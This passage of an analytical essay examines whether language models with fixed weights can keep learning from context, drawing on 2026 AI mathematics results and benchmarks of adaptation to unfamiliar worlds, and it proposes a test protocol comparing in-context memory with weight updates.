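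It is hard to call the imitation a failure when it learns faster than the original algorithm, and there is little reason to want the original where a shortcut works better. But the shortcut may not extend to other kinds of games. If the goal moved according to an unfamiliar rule, returning to the same square would be useless, while an algorithm that kept updating weights might still make progress. Algorithm distillation therefore disproves the broad claim that fixed weights can't reproduce improvement over time, but it leaves open whether they can reproduce years of improvement.

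### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics is the closest case so far to the sealed data centre, because a model can work for a long time without new data and a computer can check the result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing on the scale of a ChatGPT Pro session, which the paper very roughly converts to between one and 20 million tokens. OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

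The results meet one of Byrnes's criteria for real learning, the ability to work out things that nobody has demonstrated. No training text contained these proofs. But meeting this criterion doesn't show whether the model formed new concepts while it worked or combined concepts it had already learned in training.

The most closely studied case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all its "nontrivial" zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Before October, mathematicians knew only that the real parts lay between 0 and 1, excluding a thin region near each edge. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry means that no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8.

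Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof reveals hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques appear in the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the paper presenting the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

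Other specialists recognised familiar tools in unfamiliar places:

- In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in two "deeply creative" solutions to problems that had almost nothing in common.
- Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses an earlier OpenAI proof that improves on a theorem he published in 2016. It starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably already knew between them.
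- The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quotes on another OpenAI result, credits great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

Aaronson (2026) is more generous in *The Mathocalypse* and writes of "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". The two descriptions are compatible, since a new way to connect old concepts is a new idea. In the first section's terms, the proofs experts have examined look like new combinations, though of very high quality.

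This supports Byrnes's view of where the skill comes from. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem about a month before OpenAI's proof, and it made little progress. The comparison suggests that better weights made much of the difference, though the successful model may also have had more computing time.

The same results make his argument less important in practice. Many people would have said that proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis required new concepts, but a model did it with existing ones. Byrnes may be right that frozen models can't form new concepts, but if combining known ideas can take mathematics this far, that inability may limit them much less than it seems to.

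### Building on what came before

Byrnes also requires that new learning build on earlier learning, and OpenAI's release shows signs of this. One result in it is a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, that proof relies on two other new results from the release, and four papers cite the quasi-Riemann proof. These chains of results are short, but results recorded in text can clearly support further results.

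On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much longer proof, of the full Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten tokens per line, that would be 170 million tokens, far more than any current context window can hold. Alpöge and Claude must have worked on it in pieces and stored finished parts elsewhere.

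Lean suits this way of working. Once the computer has checked a theorem, a model can use it without reading its proof, so a library of theorems serves as external notes that the model can safely build on. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes other projects of this size. A swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which no single person had fully understood. People had already done the mathematics in both cases, so these projects show that systems can organise an enormous argument but don't show that they can invent one.

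We could learn more from the Riemann proof, but mathematicians can't yet say what ideas it contains. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has released no paper explaining it in ordinary language, and that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. We can't conclude much from length alone, but mathematicians often introduce concepts to shorten long arguments, so a proof that rests on powerful new concepts might shrink a great deal once someone identifies them.

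The proof's existence doesn't show whether it needed new concepts. Williams reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas that had seemed unrelated. Byrnes's argument rules out a frozen model inventing a new type of mathematics, but not finding a new connection. A human mathematician also took part, which makes it harder to credit any new concept to Claude's context.

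Three features of this evidence limit what we can infer from it about a sealed century. The first is selection. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or 9%. Problems that require new concepts may be concentrated among the other 91%. Henry Wilton also complains in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI hasn't explained how it chose the problems.

The second is that people posed them. Nicholas Williams writes in the same collection that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. A well-chosen conjecture reflects much earlier thinking about which concepts matter, and the models in Byrnes's data centre would have to do that thinking themselves.

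The third is that mathematics gives unusually reliable feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That might cover much of experimental science, but experiments are slower than a proof checker and their results are often ambiguous. A model that misinterprets a result may build on the mistake for a long time before anything contradicts it.

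### What would change the verdict?

Byrnes would be wrong about the textbook if a frozen model could read one on a science whose concepts it lacked, find errors in it and correctly predict things the book didn't cover. Solving the exercises wouldn't be enough, since a model might do that by matching them to worked examples. He would be wrong about the data centre if the model's discoveries then kept leading to further ones, without progress levelling off over thousands of sessions.

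Amodei's suggestion would be wrong if progress from a longer context did level off while training on the same experience continued to help. Suppose two copies of a model enter an unfamiliar environment. One has frozen weights and the full record of its experience in context, and the other regularly trains on the record. After a million tokens, both succeed at 40% of tasks. If the frozen copy reaches 45% after 100 million tokens and the trained copy reaches 80%, context has not replaced weight updates. If both reach 80%, context has replaced them, at least for that environment.

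The Riemann proof may also provide evidence as mathematicians work through it. If Claude developed a substantial new theory during the project and then used it throughout, while its weights stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument. A proof that only combines known techniques in new ways would fit his argument but wouldn't refute Amodei, whose case depends on how much a model can do with the concepts it already has.

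## How should generalisation to unfamiliar, non-human settings be tested?

The meaning of a score on a test of adaptation depends on which system was tested. The system could be a model snapshot alone, a snapshot with useful information in its context, a snapshot that can also keep notes and run programs, or a developer that can retrain its model between attempts.

### Four systems under test

| System | What can change | What a failure suggests | What a success suggests |
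|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot alone | Nothing | The weights don't already contain the answer | The environment was probably not new |
| Snapshot with context | Activations | The model couldn't use the information it received | The model can learn this from its context |
| Snapshot with notes and tools | Context, files and programs | The model or its harness fell short | The whole system can adapt, perhaps by turning the problem into a familiar one |
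| Developer that can retrain | Everything, including the weights | The developer lacked data, feedback or time | The environment is learnable, but the earlier snapshot might still fail in it |

Researchers can check whether an environment is new by testing a snapshot alone. If the environment is new, the snapshot should do no better than guessing. *LingGym* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about languages described in published grammar books. When models received only the raw sentences, without grammatical information, they still beat the 25% expected from guessing. They had probably seen some of the material in training.

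Two studies of unusual programming languages show how much the other differences matter. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 short programming problems that the best models always solve in Python. The models had to write their solutions in languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, used the same problems but let models work as agents. The agents could run their programs, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 took part in both studies:

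| What GPT-5.4 had | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2.5% |
| Documentation and three worked examples | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code | 6.2% |
| A lasting workspace, but it had to write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| The same workspace, with no restriction on method | 99% |

In the last row, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing Brainfuck directly, so that Python kept track of the memory cells. Claude Opus 4.6 used the same method. On one problem, the 1,884-character program it wrote directly failed, and it then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed.

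The 99% would matter most to a company with an odd internal programming language, but the lower figures are a better guide to how the model would cope without an interpreter, or without a familiar language to translate from.

Results also depend on the form of any notes the model is given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. It still solved 12 when given a written description of the successful strategy, but solved 64 when given a small library of helper code that contained no solutions.

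A developer that can retrain its model is harder to test, because it can respond to one failure by generating thousands of training tasks. Singh and colleagues automatically generated 4,000 pairs of ordinary and changed computer tasks to train their small model. A model's current failure is therefore weak evidence of what its developer could achieve in a few months.

### Why novelty expires

Once a test is public, developers can train later versions of a model on it or on generated imitations. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a model can invent and solve the imitations itself, and after training on millions of them, it may need hardly any adaptation to solve a new task. Copies and discussions of a test can also enter the training data by accident.

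A rising score across releases therefore reflects both better adaptation and broader training. Suppose researchers evaluate two model snapshots on an old test and a new one. The older snapshot finished training before either test existed, while the newer one finished after the old test became public but before anyone wrote the new test.

| Snapshot | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 20% |
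| Newer | 70% | 35% |

The older snapshot had seen neither test and did equally well on both, which suggests they are about equally hard. The newer one gained 50 points on the old test but only 15 on the new one. About 35 of the 50 points therefore depend on training that resembled the old test. The other 15 may reflect better adaptation, or broader training that helps with both tests.

Three precautions slow this process, but none stops it:

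- **Hidden sets** prevent a model from memorising the answers. They don't help much if the hidden tasks closely resemble public ones, so the ARC Prize Foundation recommends making them deliberately different. Testing a commercial model on hidden tasks also sends them to the company's servers.
- **Freshly generated tasks** are new each time, but a model can learn how the generator works. After enough practice, every task from it is a new instance of a known kind.
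- **Fixed snapshots** cannot have trained on a test that somebody wrote later. Researchers can keep an open model for this purpose, but the results describe a model that may be out of date.

Sharma and Chopra instead rely for protection on Brainfuck being rare, with about 340 times fewer public code repositories than Python, and on developers having little commercial reason to train on it. But a well-known benchmark gives them a reason, and a Brainfuck interpreter makes it easy to generate and check exercises.

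### Easy for people does not mean non-human

Designers often keep only the tasks that people can solve. This shows that the tasks are fair, but it also favours tasks that fit human expectations. Suppose designers write 50 games with intuitive rules and 50 with alien ones, and each tester has a 40% chance of finishing an intuitive game and a 5% chance of finishing an alien one. If the designers follow ARC-AGI-3's rule and keep a game when at least two of ten testers finish it, they will keep about 48 intuitive games and four alien ones.

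This favours language models as well as people, because human writing is full of the same expectations. A model that does well on the final set may have learned how people think a game should work.

A task can be hard for people without being non-human. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but multiplication is a human procedure. To judge how non-human a task is, we have to look at its rules and at what its designers assumed.

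### Changing the laws of physics

Early tests changed one rule of a familiar task and told the model about the change. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on "counterfactual" tasks of this sort, including addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models generally did much worse than on the normal versions, though often better than chance. In newer tests, the model has to discover the rule itself.

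*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, half of which are kept private. In some, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and in another a force periodically reverses direction. The model is told that the laws may differ from ours. It places test particles, observes where they go and plans its next experiment. It must then explain the law in words and write a program that predicts how other particles will move. It passes only if both the explanation and the program are good enough.

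Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five. The strongest models still failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as extra dimensions or several kinds of particle. To separate skill at collecting evidence from skill at interpreting it, the researchers sometimes chose the experiments at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments, while open models did about equally well either way.

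*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let models explore a simulated room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns without telling them to look for a law. Fourteen scenes each had one altered physical law. In one scene, for example, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together. A fifteenth scene had normal physics.

GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other eleven models never did. When the researchers told Astra that laws might have changed and gave it a clue about the scene, it succeeded 28.6% of the time. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. The normal scene served as a control, since a model that reported strange physics everywhere could otherwise seem good at detecting altered laws. Across all the models, over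 a third of reports on the normal scene contained a false anomaly or an unsupported explanation.

The marking was strict. One Astra report correctly noted that two red balls attracted each other, but failed because it hadn't established how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, marked the reports, and the two OpenAI models in the test got the highest marks for evidence. A second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

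These worlds still contain objects that move through space and push or pull on one another. In the first section's terms, most of them test changed behaviour, and those with hidden structure may require new combinations of ideas from physics.

### Scrambled names and invented languages

Another approach is to keep the rules and disguise everything that would help a model recognise them. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, gave agents 28 software tools for jobs such as listing files. In the scrambled version, each tool had a random name such as "fn_3d8a", and its inputs and outputs had meaningless labels. Even the words for success and failure were random. An agent had to complete five tasks in a row:

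| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled, with some names reassigned between tasks | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Scrambled, with reassigned names, random failures and time limits | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

The first row, the control, shows that most models could do the tasks when they understood the tools. The newest models coped easily with scrambling alone. When names changed, the agents mostly tried one tool after another. They could instead have checked what the old name now did, tried the name that used to do that job, and repeated this until they found the right tool. A lasting memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 50% in the hardest condition.

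Disguising a familiar task also fails if the model recognises the original. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take numbers from 1 to 9 and win with three that add up to 15. The two games have the same structure because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Models often identified the original game and played about as well as before.

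Stronger models depend less on meaningful names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems with normal names and none with meaningless ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with normal names and 152 with meaningless ones.

The choice of meaningless names can change the result. When *Lomekwi* (2026) used pronounceable words such as "mifkand", Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around them, with a "wardbane" and victory messages that didn't exist. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tracked random strings better than placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", perhaps because similar names are easy to confuse. A careful test should therefore use several sets of names.

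Invented languages remove familiar words but usually keep familiar meanings. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and several open models the rules of fictional languages but no example sentences. The correct answers went against common patterns in text, yet some models produced exact translations. This shows that instructions can sometimes override those patterns.

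Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, used 21 existing invented languages. Some borrow their words from natural languages, as Interlingua does, and others have words made up from scratch, as Klingon does. The results separate three effects:

- **Earlier knowledge:** Open models scored 35.2 when translating borrowed-word languages into English and 14.5 for made-up ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct translation.
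- **Context:** Relevant dictionary entries raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 9.8 points for made-up languages and 5.1 for borrowed ones.
- **Weight updates:** With training, the same model improved smoothly on borrowed-word languages. On made-up ones it hardly improved for the first 16,000 tokens, then improved steeply.

All 21 languages are public, however, so none is certain to be new to a model.

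### Comparing context and weights on the same experience

Two recent studies come close to the comparison we need. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Models played each game five or ten times. Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points between its first and last attempts when it had the complete record of earlier attempts in its context, compared with 0.3 points when it had no memory of them.

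Li and colleagues also checked whether models had learned the rule or just the answer. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rule stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5's gain per attempt fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. Some models had remembered the position of a successful choice on a menu, which didn't help once the menu changed.

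That study didn't update any weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adapting through context with adapting through weight updates on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so the scores measure what it had learned from earlier ones.

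| Qwen3.5-9B | Average success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts in context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context helped more, but on database tasks it also led the model to submit answers more often without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored the checks. Another weight-update method, which trained the model to imitate the answers it gives when it has extra information, scored 27.1%, so a poor result from one training method doesn't rule out others. The environments were familiar, and each had only 21 to 44 tasks, which gave the weight updates little to learn from.

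### A protocol for separating the routes

The following protocol applies the same comparison to worlds that no person designed individually. All the numbers are illustrative.

Each world is a row of six symbols, each with four possible values. Each of the six actions rewrites one symbol, and the new value depends on two symbols in the row. A program chooses at random which two symbols matter (the wiring) and fills in a table with the result for each of their 16 combinations. The system succeeds if it brings the row into one of a few target states within 20 actions. It sees the symbols and a signal when it succeeds, but no explanation. The worlds have no lasting objects or familiar space, although actions and goals are still human ideas.

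The designers keep only worlds that a program with full knowledge of the rules can nearly always solve, and in which random actions succeed about 5% of the time. They then compare four learners:

- **Snapshot without memory:** the harness clears the context after every attempt.
- **Snapshot with memory:** the context contains the record of all earlier attempts.
- **Updated snapshot:** reinforcement learning changes the weights after each batch of attempts, and the harness clears the context.
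- **Small network:** it starts with random weights and learns only from this world.

Each learner makes one scored attempt at each stage in each of 200 worlds, and learns separately in each world. A success rate of 50% then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Plotting success against the number of actions taken so far would give these points:

| Learner | 0 actions | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
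|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Snapshot without memory | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Snapshot with memory | 12% | 30% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Updated snapshot | 12% | 13% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Small network | 5% | 5% | 6% | 20% | 75% |

On its first attempt, the snapshot succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 5% for random actions. This advantage might come from prior knowledge of these worlds or from learning during the 20 actions. To find out, researchers can repeat the first attempt while hiding what the actions do. If success falls to 5%, the advantage came from learning during the attempt, but if it stays at 12%, it came from prior knowledge and the worlds are less new than they seemed.

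Prior knowledge can also speed up later learning. After 20,000 actions, the updated snapshot is 40 points ahead of the small network. Part of this lead may come from the snapshot's size or design, so a stricter comparison would train a copy of the same model from random weights. If the small network were ahead, pretraining might be hindering learning.

After 2,000 actions, in-context memory raises the success rate by 36 points. To test whether the model is using what it learned about this particular world, researchers can replace the record with an equally long one from another world and see whether success drops back to about 12%. Memory adds almost nothing more between 2,000 and 20,000 actions. At ten tokens per action, 20,000 actions take up 200,000 tokens, which fits in a large context window, so lost records can't explain why progress stops.

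After 200,000 actions, the snapshot with updated weights succeeds 80% of the time with an empty context, up from 12% at the start. It learns more slowly than the snapshot with memory at first but overtakes it between 2,000 and 20,000 actions.

The next test measures transfer. The learners spend 20,000 actions in one world and then 2,000 in another, with new tables and new symbols. The wiring also changes for some learners but stays the same for the others.

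| Success after 2,000 actions in the new world | No earlier world | Same wiring | Different wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot with memory | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Updated snapshot | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| Small network | 6% | 15% | 6% |

The updated snapshot gains 20 points from earlier experience with the same wiring and 7 from experience with different wiring. About 13 points therefore come from knowing the wiring, and 7 from general habits, such as trying every action before making a plan. The snapshot with memory gains only when the wiring is the same.

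To test retention, the learners spend 20,000 actions in the second world and then return to the first. Suppose the score of the snapshot with memory falls from 50% to 49%, and that of the updated snapshot falls from 60% to 38%. The updated snapshot has lost 22 of the 48 points it gained in the first world. The snapshot with memory has lost only one point, but deleting the record would reduce its score to 12%.

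*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses similar measures of transfer and retention, and shows that models can also forget what they learn outside their weights. When a method that keeps rewriting a model's instructions was tested, the model's performance on finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly to its starting level after the method rewrote the instructions for biology. A summary that the model keeps revising may have the same problem, which a complete record avoids.

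The protocol can also let a developer retrain the snapshot before the test, for example on 10,000 other worlds from the same generator. If the snapshot with memory then reached 85% after 2,000 actions instead of 48%, it would have learned how to learn these worlds from context. But each world would now be a new instance of a known task, so a fair test of broader generalisation would require a different generator, written after the snapshot's training ended.

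These worlds are small enough that the arithmetic is easy. An agent that can write code might fill in the tables and search for a route to a target, much as GPT-5.4 used Python to write Brainfuck. A real test would therefore need to use larger worlds and report results with and without tools separately.

### Setting a baseline without people

Human performance is a poor baseline for such worlds. A person might fail because six changing symbols overload their working memory, even if they would understand the rules on paper. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. In Learn2Play Bench, the best human player of each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But each of those players was the best of 21 to 30 students, while the model's score was an average over three trials. When scores were averaged across all attempts, the model scored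 61.0 and the same players scored 53.5.

Random actions provide a lower baseline. ARC-AGI-3's developers ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone couldn't complete any level after the tutorial. Random search had beaten some early games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winning entry there was a small network that learned during play which actions had any effect. It scored 12.58% on hidden games, ahead of every entry that used a language model, but took about 256,000 actions.

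A program that knows the rules provides an upper baseline. Researchers can also tell the model the rules to see whether it can succeed when it has nothing to discover. AGNI's disclosure condition is similar in that it reveals a change.

In a generated world, we can calculate how much evidence a learner needs. Each world in the protocol has six tables of 16 entries, or 96 in total, and each action reveals one entry, so seeing them all takes at least 96 actions. If every entry were equally likely to come up, random exploration would take about 500 actions on average. A snapshot that still fails half the time after 20,000 actions has probably seen all the evidence it needs but hasn't made full use of it. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well people do.

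Judging whether a system understands a world is harder. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 predicted movements most accurately, but Claude Opus 4.7's explanations scored higher on an expert-written marking scheme. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 sometimes fitted the data without understanding it. In a truly non-human world, though, a system might understand well but in terms that don't translate into the concepts of a human marking scheme.

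*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests systems only on their behaviour. The system first explores without any reward, then faces tasks in a modified version of the environment. A system that has learned how the environment works can succeed at these tasks even if it can't explain what it learned, while one that has only fitted a curve to its observations is likely to fail.
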